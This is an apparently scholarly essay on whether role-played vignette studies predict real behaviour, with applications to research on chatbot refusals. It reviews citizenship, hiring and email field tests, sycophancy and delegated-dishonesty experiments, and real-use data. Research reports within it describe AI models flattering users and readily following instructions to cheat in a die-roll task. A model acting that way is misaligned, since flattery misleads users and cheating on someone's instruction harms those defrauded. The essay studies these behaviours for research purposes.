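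*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends measuring motivation before assigning people to groups and recording effort during the task, for example through active time and the number of questions they ask the AI. Access to AI may make people more engaged, so some of the measured uplift may come from extra effort. A determined attacker would have made that effort anyway, and so would gain less from the AI than the volunteers did.

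### Risk and selection

Volunteers in a supervised laboratory don't fear arrest, and an ethics board limits their risk of injury. An attacker might avoid asking a commercial chatbot the most useful questions in case the company is watching. The volunteers ask freely, so the study would overstate the help a cautious attacker gets. A reckless attacker might take dangerous shortcuts that no study could allow and achieve more than the volunteers did.

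Skill can also bias the estimate in either direction. Laboratory employees and students probably perform better than many attackers would, so their results overstate what an attacker can do with AI. But if they would also succeed without AI, the study cannot show uplift. According to the pilot paper, its task had this problem, since people with only the internet could complete most of it, although the help from experts makes it hard to be sure.

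Volunteers' skill with AI also affects how much it helps them. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected a person who had never used generative AI to show little uplift at first, but to do much better after six months of learning. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that participants often use the AI less than researchers expect. A one-day study of beginners could therefore easily underestimate the danger from an attacker who has months to learn. Training volunteers first reduces this error, but may overstate what an attacker who never learns could do.

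Attackers are also rare and unusual, while a study measures the average for ordinary people. An AI that doesn't help 99 out of 100 volunteers may still be dangerous if the other one resembles the people who would try to misuse it. Exceptional users therefore matter more in a study of weapons than in a study of a consumer product, where the average user is often the right one to study.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers define the population they want to know about separately from the sample they tested, and state when readers should not extrapolate. It lists different incentives and different levels of risk among the changes that require further evidence, and any claim about attackers based on volunteers involves both.

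### Performance and judgment

Uplift studies measure what people can do, while refusal studies measure how people judge a reply. Volunteers can't complete a laboratory task by pretending to have the skill. In the Los Alamos pilot, the researchers tested the samples with laboratory equipment and found that two people who had finished every stage had not made the intended product. Researchers can't test a frustration rating of 6 out of 7 in this way.

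If an unmotivated volunteer with no special skills completes a task, a motivated person with similar skills and equipment could probably complete it too. Failure is much weaker evidence, because the volunteer may not have cared enough or the researchers may have chosen the wrong task. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift on one route to an attack does not rule out uplift on other routes. Participants' ratings of a refusal don't support a similar inference, because real users may be either more or less annoyed than the participants.

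Both kinds of study still use participants who differ from the people they represent and who have less to gain and less to fear than a real attacker. Participants' expectations can also affect the results of both. People in an uplift study know whether they have the AI, and Paskov and colleagues warn that the results may partly reflect participants' beliefs about what AI can do. Someone who expects the AI to be very capable may persist longer, while someone in the control group may see little point in trying.

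Incomplete role adoption affects refusal studies more than uplift studies. In an uplift study, the assigned motive matters mainly because it might make participants work harder, and researchers can encourage hard work with money. A refusal study measures how participants react to being thwarted, which depends on their having wanted something. Paying them for obtaining the information would give them something to want, but they would be reacting to the loss of a bonus, not to the failure of a plan to defraud somebody.

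The two kinds of study overlap when an uplift study leaves the AI's safeguards switched on. A participant whose request the AI refuses must then decide whether to rephrase it, look elsewhere or give up. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that refusals can lower performance, and recommends reporting whether safeguards were active. Records of what these participants did next would be better evidence about persistence than a rating, because they show behaviour. However, the participants would still have had nothing they cared about at stake.

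## Vignette surveys checked against behaviour in the field

Researchers cannot compare uplift studies with real attacks, but for more ordinary decisions, social scientists have compared people's answers to written scenarios with what people did, using votes, job applications and misdirected emails. The respondents answered as themselves, from their own motives, so these comparisons show how well vignettes predict behaviour without an assigned intention. That accuracy is probably an upper limit for role-play studies.

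### How a survey isolates one attribute

In a *factorial vignette* survey, respondents read short descriptions in which the researcher varies several attributes at random. A respondent might read about a 35-year-old Turkish man who speaks good German and has lived in Switzerland for 14 years, and decide whether he should become a citizen. The next description might change his origin, language skills or both. A *conjoint* design presents the same attributes in a CV-like table. In a *paired* conjoint, respondents see two profiles side by side and either judge each one or must choose between them.

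Suppose respondents reject 30% of the profiles of applicants from Turkey and 13% of those from the Netherlands. The computer chose every other attribute at random, so the Turkish applicants are on average as old, as educated and as fluent as the Dutch ones. The effect of Turkish rather than Dutch origin on the rejection rate is then 30 − 13 = 17 percentage points. Researchers usually estimate all the effects at once in a regression, which compares each value of an attribute with a reference value.

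The effect of one attribute is an average over the others, so it depends on which ones the survey includes. If employers ignore an applicant's origin when the grades are excellent, a survey with many excellent applicants will find a smaller effect of origin than a survey with average ones. A factorial survey of refusals would likewise combine every motive with every reply. Zheng and colleagues did not do this within either of their conditions.

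### Swiss votes on citizenship

Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Voters received a leaflet with a short description of each applicant before voting by secret ballot. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) used these votes to test five survey designs.

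In 2014, the researchers recruited 1,979 citizens of the same municipalities by telephone and gave each ten online tasks with invented applicants. The profiles listed seven attributes, including origin, education and language skills, that closely matched those on the leaflets. They randomly assigned respondents to the designs and analysed only people aged 30 or over who said they had voted in such referendums.

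In the real votes, country of origin mattered far more than anything else. Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were rejected 15 to 19 percentage points more often than similar applicants from the Netherlands. A high level of education lowered the rejection rate by about 3 points, and sex and age made almost no difference.

The table shows how far each survey's estimates were from 21 such effects in the real votes. The correlation is between the real applicants' rejection rates as predicted from the survey and as predicted from the votes.

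| Design | Average error, in points | Largest error, in points | Correlation | Respondents who accepted everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired conjoint | 2 | 9 | 0.75 | 56% |
| Paired vignette | 3 | 15 | 0.49 | 63% |
| Single conjoint | 5 | 19 | 0.49 | 70% |
| Single vignette | 4 | 17 | 0.44 | 72% |
| Paired conjoint, forced choice | 4 | 21 | 0.58 | – |
| Paired conjoint, forced choice, university sample | 7 | 28 | 0.23 | – |

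The average errors look more impressive than they are, because most of the real effects were close to zero. Four of the 21 effects were for Turkey and the countries of the former Yugoslavia. A guess that no attribute mattered would have missed these four by about 17 points each, which adds only 4 × 17 / 21 ≈ 3 points to the average error. The single vignette, with an average error of 4 points, was therefore hardly better than that guess, and it found no clear effect of origin. The paired conjoint did much better, reproducing the large penalties for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants almost exactly. Its largest error on any attribute was 9 points.

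The single vignette also most resembled the leaflets, so similarity to the real task did not make a survey accurate. Hainmueller and colleagues think paired profiles worked better because they made respondents more attentive. People who saw pairs spent about 60% more time on the tasks, and fewer of them accepted every applicant. Respondents who accept everyone without reading shrink every measured effect towards zero, as do role players who ignore their assigned motive.

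Even the best design, the paired conjoint, underestimated the rejection rate, predicting 21% when the real rate was 37%. Its results correctly showed which applicants faced discrimination, but would have been a poor forecast of how many would be rejected.

Several features of this case favour vignettes. The respondents came from the same places as the voters and said they had taken part in such votes. The voters had also decided on the basis of a short written profile, so the survey left out little of what they knew. Respondents already had opinions about immigration, so they did not have to imagine wanting something. Two other features made the test harder. More than ten years separated the votes from the survey, and many people might hesitate to admit that they discriminate by origin.

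Results depend heavily on who takes the survey. Hainmueller and colleagues gave students and staff at a university in Zurich the same forced-choice conjoint as one group of voters. The students and staff showed no bias against Turkish or Yugoslav applicants but penalised Germans by 10 points. They may have reported their own views quite accurately, but those views differed from the voters' views.

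### What employers say about criminal records

The best-known evidence against vignettes comes from Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian's *Walking the Talk?* (2005). Pairs of young men with similar invented CVs first applied for entry-level jobs with 350 employers in Milwaukee. One man in each pair, chosen at random, reported a criminal record. Several months later, according to Princeton University's *Employers not as open to hiring ex-cons as they claim*, the researchers surveyed the same employers by telephone. The researchers described Chad, a 23-year-old with good references who had just served 12 months in prison for a drug offence, and asked how likely the employer was to hire him.

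Of the employers who answered, 62% said they were somewhat or very likely to hire Chad. In the field, employers had called back only 17% of the white applicants with a record and 5% of the black ones. The employers' answers also seemed unrelated to their own behaviour. Among those with usable data from both stages, 7 of the 96 who said they would hire Chad had called back the applicant with a record, compared with 4 of the 60 who said they would not.

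The gap between 62% and the callback rates is weaker evidence of insincerity than it looks. Employers also called back only 34% of white applicants and 14% of black applicants without a record. An employer may be willing to hire Chad and still prefer someone else, and in the field every applicant with a record competed with at least one similar man who had none. The survey did not describe a version of Chad without a record, so it cannot show how much a record matters to employers. It measured only the overall level of willingness to hire, and levels were also wrong in the Swiss surveys.

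The finding of no link between employers' answers and callbacks is also uncertain, because it rests on 11 callbacks. Brauer, Day and Hammond calculated in *Do Employers "Walk the Talk" After All* that the study had only a 22% to 66% chance of detecting even a strong association, depending on how they grouped the employers' answers. With the original grouping, their estimate of the difference in callback rates between willing and unwilling employers ranges from −9 to +8 percentage points. The data are therefore compatible with either no relationship or a strong one.

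### The same employers, eight weeks later

Forster and Neugebauer (2024) ran a much larger test in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*. They sent 3,002 invented applications to employers advertising apprenticeships in Germany and recorded which ones led to an invitation to an interview or an assessment test. Eight weeks later, they asked the same employers to take an online survey, without revealing that the earlier application had been fake. The 480 employers who completed it each saw a short cover letter, a CV and a school certificate for eight applicants, rather than a sentence or two about each, and decided whom they would invite.

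| | Real applications | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants invited | 54% | 59% |
| Effect of a Turkish rather than a German name | −7.0 points | −0.1 points |
| Effect of having started and left higher education | +2.8 points | −5.0 points |

The survey showed none of the discrimination against applicants with Turkish names that appeared in the field. The researchers had expected this, because discrimination is illegal and employers might hide it. The survey also showed a penalty for leaving higher education that did not appear in the field. The researchers had expected it to do better on education, since employers can openly prefer one school career to another. Both differences between the survey and the field are too large for chance to be a likely explanation.

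Forster and Neugebauer then looked for respondents who answered more accurately. They separated people who tend to give flattering answers about themselves from those who don't, and fast readers from slow ones. None of these groups reproduced the 7-point penalty. Restricting the field data to employers who had also answered the survey did not help either. This suggests that refusal researchers may not be able to repair role-played answers by excluding careless participants.

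Pickett (2025) objected in *Invalidating Factorial Survey Experiments Using Invalid Comparisons Is Bad Practice* that the two halves of the study were too different to compare. The survey included applicants with better and worse grades than those in the field, and others with a lower school certificate. Only 310 of the survey's 3,840 profiles (8%) matched the field applications in grades, social background and schooling. The names and photographs also differed, and the employers in the survey knew that researchers were watching.

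In their reply, *Validating Factorial Survey Experiments*, Forster and Neugebauer (2025) reported that controlling for the particular names and photographs did not change the survey's results. They also argued that some differences between the survey and the field are unavoidable, because respondents always know that they are in a survey and no researcher can control which real applicants compete for a job.

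Pickett's objection makes it harder to blame the failure on hypothetical answers alone, but it does not make vignettes safer to use for prediction. If modest changes in the mix of applicants can hide a 7-point effect, vignettes that differ far more from real life, as most do, are even less safe. Showing participants a single invented exchange with a chatbot is a much larger departure from real use than a change of photographs.

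Swiss voters revealed a bias against Turkish applicants in a survey while German recruiters did not, and the reason is unclear. The voters may have regarded their preference as a legitimate political opinion, whereas a recruiter who admits to discrimination is admitting to breaking the law. Or recruiters may discriminate without noticing when they skim applications, but not when a survey makes them compare candidates carefully. If so, even honest and attentive respondents can mispredict their own behaviour.

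### An email for somebody else

Petzold and Wolbring (2019), in *What Can We Learn From Factorial Surveys About Human Behavior*, avoided the problem of comparing different people by randomly dividing 280 students into two groups. Half received a real email, obviously meant for somebody else, saying that the intended recipient had won a scholarship and needed to confirm it within a month. The other half saw a picture of the email in a survey and rated how likely they were to tell the sender about the mistake. The researchers varied the recipient's name (German or Arabic) and the value of the scholarship (€100 or €897 a month).

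In the survey, 66.5% of students said they would definitely reply, but only 37.9% of those sent the email did. Some of the others may have missed it because it went to spam. Students in both groups were more likely to help when the scholarship was larger, and the name had no clear effect in either group. The researchers concluded that surveys can identify what influences behaviour even when they exaggerate how often people act.

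The field estimates are too imprecise to show close agreement with the survey. In the field, the larger scholarship raised the reply rate by 20.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 38. The interval for the Arabic name runs from about −22 to +13 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a penalty as large as the one in the German applications. The study supports the survey only on the direction of one fairly large effect.

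### Stated payments and stated intentions

Economists have mostly studied hypothetical bias by comparing what people say they would pay for something with what they actually pay. Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*, analysed 131 studies. According to a summary from Ohio State University, *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (2018), stated payments were about double the real ones. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*, cites meta-analyses in which people overstated their payments by 35% to 200%, so researchers cannot correct for the bias by halving every answer.

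Hypothetical choices can also understate how much people want to avoid something. In *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap in hypothetical and real aversive choices*, participants offered more money to avoid eating unpleasant foods when the choice was real than when it was hypothetical. People want to avoid refusals too, which is another reason to think role players may understate their frustration.

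Asking respondents to take the question seriously does not reliably reduce hypothetical bias. Many economists give people a script that explains this bias and urges them to answer as if the choice were real. Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga (2025), in *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments*, examined 12 studies that tested such scripts. Three found that the script reduced the bias, and four had mixed results.

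Most of this research concerns average answers, but Fitzgerald shows that the bias in a treatment effect cannot in general be inferred from the bias in an average. Suppose missing stakes lower the rated frustration of a bare refusal by 1 point and raise that of partial compliance by 1 point. The average across the two replies is then correct, but the difference between them is wrong by 2 points. The best Swiss survey was wrong by 16 points about the rejection rate but by only 2 points about the average effect, while the German survey came within 5 points of the invitation rate but was wrong by 7 and 8 points about the two effects. A refusal study with realistic average ratings could therefore be wrong about which refusal strategy is better.

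Real intentions are also an imperfect guide to behaviour. Petzold and Wolbring cite a meta-analysis by Armitage and Conner (2001) that found a correlation of 0.47 between intentions and behaviour, so differences in intention account for about 22% of the variation in behaviour (0.47² ≈ 0.22). Webb and Sheeran (2006) measured how much behaviour changes when intentions change, which a correlation doesn't show. *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* combined 47 experiments that had succeeded in changing people's intentions. Intentions changed by 0.66 standard deviations on average, and behaviour by 0.36, a little over half as much.

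Those participants were reporting their own intentions. A role player who says that an identity thief would stop using a chatbot after a bare refusal is guessing at someone else's intention, and even if the guess is right, the thief might not act on it.

### When a vignette predicts behaviour

In *When Do Factorial Survey Experiments Predict Real Behavior*, Möller and Petzold review 16 studies like these and attribute the mixed results to differences in social norms and in how much sacrifice the behaviour requires. When norms are weak or the behaviour requires little sacrifice, vignettes often identify what influences people but overstate how often they act. When a strong norm applies and following it requires a large sacrifice, as in hiring discrimination, vignettes tend to get both the influences and the frequency wrong, because respondents can say they would follow the norm without having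 to make the sacrifice.

This explains most of the results above. Replying to a misdirected email takes a minute and voting against an applicant takes no real effort, but an employer has to spend time and money on every interview. The same explanation doesn't account for the German survey, which was wrong about education even though no strong norm applies there. Surveys are therefore more likely to predict behaviour accurately when acting takes little time, effort or money and norms are weak, but these can't be the only conditions.

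The comparisons suggest several others, which the table applies to a typical refusal study with a harmful assigned motive.

| Condition | Swiss survey | German survey | Refusal study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents belong to the group in question | Yes | Yes | No |
| They hold the motive themselves | Yes | Yes | No |
| The real decision rests on a similar text | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Norms are weak or acting on them is cheap | Yes | No | No |
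| Respondents compare options side by side | In the best design | Yes | No |
| The survey and the field measure the same outcome | Yes | Yes | No |

Refusal studies match real use most closely in the text, because participants can read the chatbot's reply on a screen exactly as a real user would. But a real user has written the request, knows what came before it and can try again. The Swiss voters had none of these advantages over the survey's respondents.

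Norms and personal stakes are a bigger problem. A fraudster may lose money when a chatbot refuses to help, while a participant playing a fraudster loses nothing by agreeing that the refusal was right. Vignette studies have produced wrong results about both the causes of behaviour and its frequency in cases like this, where the norm is strong and the real user has a lot to lose. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, participants were more satisfied with refusals when they played malicious roles, and that result could be an error of this kind.

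Researchers could easily meet the condition about comparisons by showing participants two refusals of the same request. Paired surveys predicted Swiss votes better even though the voters judged applicants one at a time, so pairing could also suit studies of AI users, who normally see one reply at a time. But the German recruiters also compared applicants, so pairing alone does not make a survey accurate.

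The last condition is the hardest to meet. The Swiss researchers could compare survey votes with referendum votes, but no field record contains a frustration rating. A researcher who wants to check such a rating must first decide which behaviour it should predict, such as rephrasing the request, switching to another chatbot or giving up.

Studies that assign everyday motives come closer to meeting these conditions, because many crowdworkers use chatbots and have wanted help with a work email or a recipe. They also have no moral reason to side with the chatbot when it refuses. But the Swiss and email studies give little reason to trust the percentage who say they would leave.

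## AI experiments that compare assigned needs with participants' own

When a need is ordinary, researchers can check role-played answers by asking some participants to imagine the need and others to bring their own. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) came close to doing this for advice about personal conflicts in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They tested the effects of *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, using both imagined and real conflicts.

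### A stranger's conflict and one's own

In the first vignette study, 804 people each read about one of four conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Participants imagined they had written the post, then read a single AI reply telling them they were either in the right or in the wrong. Answering as the post's author, they rated how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising. In a second vignette study, with 801 people, the researchers reused the conflicts but told some participants that a human had written the reply.

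In the live study, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers chose at random whether to instruct the chatbot to treat the participant's actions as justified or unjustified.

The table shows how much a flattering response changed each rating compared with a critical response. All ratings use 7-point scales, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

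| Rating | First vignette study | Second vignette study | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | +0.90 (0.56 to 1.25) | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) | +0.96 (0.55 to 1.38) | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

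Every effect was in the same direction in all three studies and was smallest when the conflict was the participant's own. The effect on feeling in the right was twice as large in the first vignette study as in the live study, and the effect on willingness to make amends was 2.7 times as large. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance.

The gap for response quality is 0.18 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.6, so there may be no real difference. This fits the psychology experiments, in which people judged a described situation more accurately than they imagined its effect on them. But flattery and condemnation are very different responses, so the agreement doesn't show that vignettes can rank two similar refusal strategies.

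The effects on future use also agree fairly well, but both come from what participants said they would do. Nobody checked whether they returned to the chatbot or apologised to the other person.

### Why the ratio does not measure role-play error

These results do not establish that imagining a conflict doubles the effect of flattery, so they do not justify halving the results of other vignette studies. The two vignette studies differ from each other by 0.52 points on feeling in the right, half the gap between the first vignette study and the live study. If Cheng and colleagues had run only the second vignette study, the ratio would be 1.5 instead of 2.

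The average ratings help explain where the gap comes from. In the first vignette study, flattered participants rated themselves as more in the right than criticised participants did, by 2.04 points, or 62%. The criticised group's average was therefore about 3.3 (2.04 / 0.62). The same calculation gives the other averages in the table.

| Group | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
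|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, criticised | 3.3 | 5.2 |
| Imagined conflict, flattered | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| Own conflict, criticised | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| Own conflict, flattered | 5.2 | 4.4 |

Flattered participants felt about equally right whether the conflict was imagined or their own, but criticised participants accepted the criticism more readily when the conflict was a stranger's. People may defend their own conduct more than a stranger's, in which case the difference reflects a real error in the vignette study.

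But the criticism may also have been fairer in the vignettes. In the preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they chose posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and based the critical replies on the forum's arguments. In the live study, the critical chatbot was instructed to treat participants' actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever they had done. Some participants had presumably behaved well and were right to reject the criticism.

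Willingness to make amends followed a different pattern. Criticised participants were about as willing in their own conflicts as in imagined ones, but flattered participants were more willing in their own. Someone who has quarrelled with a friend may want to repair the friendship even after a chatbot has taken their side, whereas a vignette reader has no friendship to lose. The gap looks more like a result of vignette readers having nothing at stake, although the conflicts also differed between the studies.

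The exchanges also differed in length. Eight rounds give a chatbot more chances to persuade than one reply does, so the gap might have been even wider if the lengths had been equal. But participants in the live study could argue back, unlike vignette readers.

The live study also had a more selective sample. The researchers recruited 1,713 people and screened out the 881 who had not experienced anything "very similar" to one of four example conflicts. The vignette studies had no such requirement.

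A researcher could remove most of these differences by showing each live conversation to a second participant, who would read it as if the conflict were their own. Both people would then see the same conflict and the same chatbot replies, but only one would have lived through the conflict. The second participant still couldn't argue with the chatbot, but the comparison would come much closer to isolating the effect of imagining the conflict.

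### Recalled needs

Participants in the live study recalled a conflict but experienced the chatbot's flattery or criticism during the study, so researchers didn't have to rely on their memory of how a chatbot had treated them. A refusal study could do the same by asking participants for a request they still want answered and then assigning the refusal strategy at random. The creative writers in *Beyond Compliance* supplied their own requests for a similar reason.

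Recall has drawbacks even for everyday needs. Cheng and colleagues asked about ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes, to avoid distressing participants and because people might still change their minds about them. The results may therefore not apply to a divorce or a violent dispute. Some participants may also have settled the conflict long ago, so a low willingness to apologise could mean that they had already apologised. Participants also discussed the conflict because a researcher asked them to, while a real user has decided to seek advice.

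Recall is hardly usable for criminal aims, which people have good reason to hide.

### Paying people to cheat

Researchers can instead pay participants in a way that gives them a small motive to lie. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) used this method to study whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents, while one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

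In the first study, the researchers randomly divided 597 people into four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves, and the other three instructed a simple computer program to report for them. The table shows roughly how many people in each group were honest.

| How participants reported | Honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | 75% |
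| Chose example data to train the program | 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

A second study, in which participants could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results. Köbis and colleagues argue that people cheat more readily when they don't have to spell out the lie.

Some of the difference probably comes from how the researchers counted honesty. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a person who chose at random would be counted as honest 14% of the time. The observed rate of 15% is therefore a poor estimate of how many people are honest. The main findings also held when the researchers analysed the size of the reported rolls instead of these categories, so the counting method can't explain the whole pattern.

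Unlike role players, these participants decide for themselves whether to be dishonest, as job applicants do when they take a personality test. They also keep the money, so the study records how they behave for a real but tiny reward.

The researchers also more or less permitted the dishonesty. They offered "maximize profit" as a setting, explained how to use it and paid whatever the program reported. Some participants may have regarded the dishonesty as a legitimate move in a game. Nobody risked punishment, and the most anyone could gain by lying was 25 cents.

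A later study tested a more ordinary form of dishonesty, underreporting income. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had to report their income, and 35% of what they declared went to the Red Cross. Hiding income therefore reduced the donation to a charity that most of them supported. On average, they intended an AI agent to declare 83% of the income and a human agent to declare 85%.

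Köbis and colleagues cite research in which the die-roll task predicts fare dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive sales practices. Otherwise law-abiding people often commit these offences when the chance arises, so the task is a reasonable stand-in for asking a chatbot to pad an expense claim. But breaking into a company's network takes planning and skill and can lead to prison, and the cited research gives no evidence that people who misreport a die roll resemble those who attempt such a break-in.

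The same experiments also show that people are reluctant to pursue a dishonest aim set by someone else. The researchers paid other participants to carry out the written instructions. When told to cheat as much as possible, they complied only about 25% to 40% of the time, depending on the task, even though refusing cost them money. A crowdworker told to play a hacker has less reason to refuse, since nobody is harmed, but may feel some of the same reluctance, so an instruction may not be enough to make people adopt a malicious role.

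AI models complied with such instructions far more often, so the researchers tried adding warnings and prohibitions. They tested these on instructions that participants had already written, so the participants never saw a model refuse. A follow-up study could show them the refusal and record whether they rephrased the instruction, reported the rolls themselves or gave up. That would measure how people with a real dishonest motive respond to a refusal, at least when they stand to gain 25 cents.

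### Assigned conversations and real ones

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied emotional use of ChatGPT through a trial and an analysis of ordinary users. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. One group received a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for, and another received impersonal topics, such as the history of technology. A third group chose their own topics. The researchers also assigned each person to text or to one of two voice versions, one of which was designed to be more emotionally engaging.

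Participants assigned personal topics could talk about their own lives, but had no particular wish to do so that day. At average levels of use, they ended the trial slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, by 0.03 on a four-point scale, and slightly less emotionally dependent on the chatbot, by 0.06 on a five-point scale. These results do not show that people who turn to ChatGPT for comfort are protected from dependence, because those people choose the conversation to get something from it, whereas the trial assigned only the topic.

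Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, compare the trial with real use. They used automated classifiers to look for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or expressing affection, in more than 3 million conversations. In a separate preliminary sample of about 400,000 conversations, most of these cues appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, where users couldn't choose between voice and text, there was no clear sign that voice produced more of them.

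Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. If so, a developer who looked only at the records would blame the voice feature for emotional conversations that its users already wanted. But self-selection may not explain the whole difference between the trial and real use, because the researchers had also changed the personality of both voices, and nearly 70% of participants had never used voice mode before.

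The trial has the opposite weakness. The researchers expected assigned tasks to reduce the emotional use they could measure, because most such use is voluntary. Most participants did little more than the required five minutes a day. Among real users, emotional conversations were concentrated in a small minority. Even in a group of about 6,000 heavy users of voice mode, most people rarely or never showed most of the cues, while a few showed them in more than half their conversations.

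A trial of ordinary volunteers contains few people who are intensely attached to a chatbot. Each combination of topic and mode had about 109 participants. If one user in 100 were this attached, a group of that size would contain about one of them on average, and a third of such groups would contain none. Dropout may have changed the mix further, since only 39% of the 2,539 people recruited completed the study.

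Real-use data also has limits. To protect privacy, nobody read the conversations, and the researchers knew too little about users to tell whether a growing attachment came from the chatbot or from something like a bereavement. They also thought users should consent before any experiment on their emotional well-being, which ruled out secretly varying the chatbot's behaviour.

### Patients who were not ill

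In the trial reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) assigned participants their entire need. They gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom descriptions of an illness written in the second person, with openings such as "You have a persistent headache". Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three AI models, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches.

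When the researchers gave the full descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group did better. Participants with AI chose the correct next step in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about as often as the control group. The models date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current chatbots, but how participants used them is still relevant here.

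One objection is that the participants were not ill. Bean and colleagues accept that their design left out the urgency and stress of having dangerous symptoms, and explain that they used written cases to limit the risk to participants. They recommend more realistic tests once chatbots succeed in tests with written cases.

The objection matters most for how people described their symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read, the participant's first message gave only part of the relevant information, although the full description was on the screen. A person in pain would probably take more care, and could answer a question about where it hurts without looking it up. But a real patient has no summary written by doctors to copy from, and may be too frightened or confused to give a clear account. Real patients could therefore do better or worse than the participants.

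The comparison between AI users and the control group is more reliable, because nobody in either group was ill. It is not completely reliable, since a chatbot's answers depend more than a website's on how well the user describes the problem.

A later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, analysed 9,347 visits by real patients. Its AI system assisted clinicians, so patients still described their symptoms to a trained person. The trial therefore can't show how ill people would manage with a chatbot on their own.

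Bean and colleagues also tried replacing the participants with an AI model instructed to act as a patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the human participants did. Their performance on a particular illness did not predict how well people would do on it. Human participants with an assigned illness still made human mistakes, such as leaving out a symptom or ignoring a correct suggestion.

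### How close each design comes to a held motive

The table orders these designs from the most to the least independent motive.

| Design | Source of the motive | What the researchers give up |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing real use of ChatGPT | Users already have it | Random assignment, and most information about users' reasons |
| Discussing one's own past conflict | Participants had it before the study, and the researchers revive it | Identical material for everyone, people with nothing suitable to recall, and most serious or criminal matters |
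| Paying for dishonest reports | Participants want the money, and the researchers create the opportunity | High stakes, the risk of punishment and, in the die-roll task, a victim |
| Assigning a topic for conversation | Participants' own lives supply the material, but the researchers choose the subject | The user's wish to have that conversation |
| Asking a chatbot about an assigned illness | The researchers supply it, and participants act on it | Symptoms, urgency and knowledge of one's own medical history |
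| Judging a reply to an assigned conflict | The researchers supply it, and participants only react | A real relationship, and the chance to answer back |

Zheng and colleagues' refusal experiment belongs in the last row. Its malicious motives are probably further from participants' own experience than a quarrel over housework is, because most people have argued with someone they live with and few have tried to hack a company.

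The order ranks designs only by how realistic the participants' motive is, and a design near the bottom can still be the best for a particular question. In their trial, Bean and colleagues could score answers against a list written by doctors, which would have been much harder if every participant had brought a different complaint. The live study by Cheng and colleagues had a more realistic motive but no independent judgment of who was in the right.

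The best available design also depends on which users a developer wants to study. For people who want advice, comfort or help with their work, researchers can usually ask participants to bring a need of their own, and have little reason to assign one. For people with harmful aims, researchers can offer small payments for cheating, which give participants a real but weak motive to be dishonest. Evidence about stronger motives has to come from people who were already using a chatbot for harmful purposes before researchers approached them.

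## Records of real users who met refusals

Researchers have also studied recorded chatbot conversations where people made their own requests for their own reasons. Some of those people presumably had harmful aims. The records show how users vote when a chatbot refuses and whether they carry on afterwards, but they seldom show why users made their requests.

### Votes between two answers

Chatbot Arena users type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models side by side, and vote for the better one or declare a tie. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, all from single-prompt conversations. He labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a classifier that labelled the rest.

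An *ethical refusal* cites law, morality or safety. A *technical refusal* cites a limitation, such as having no access to current prices. An *ethical disclaimer* raises an ethical concern but comes with an attempt at the task.

| Type of answer | Wins | Losses | Ties | Wins against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
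| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

The classifier was right 88% of the time on answers it was not trained on. Its mistakes probably make refusals look more popular than they are, because ordinary answers mislabelled as refusals win about as often as other ordinary answers.

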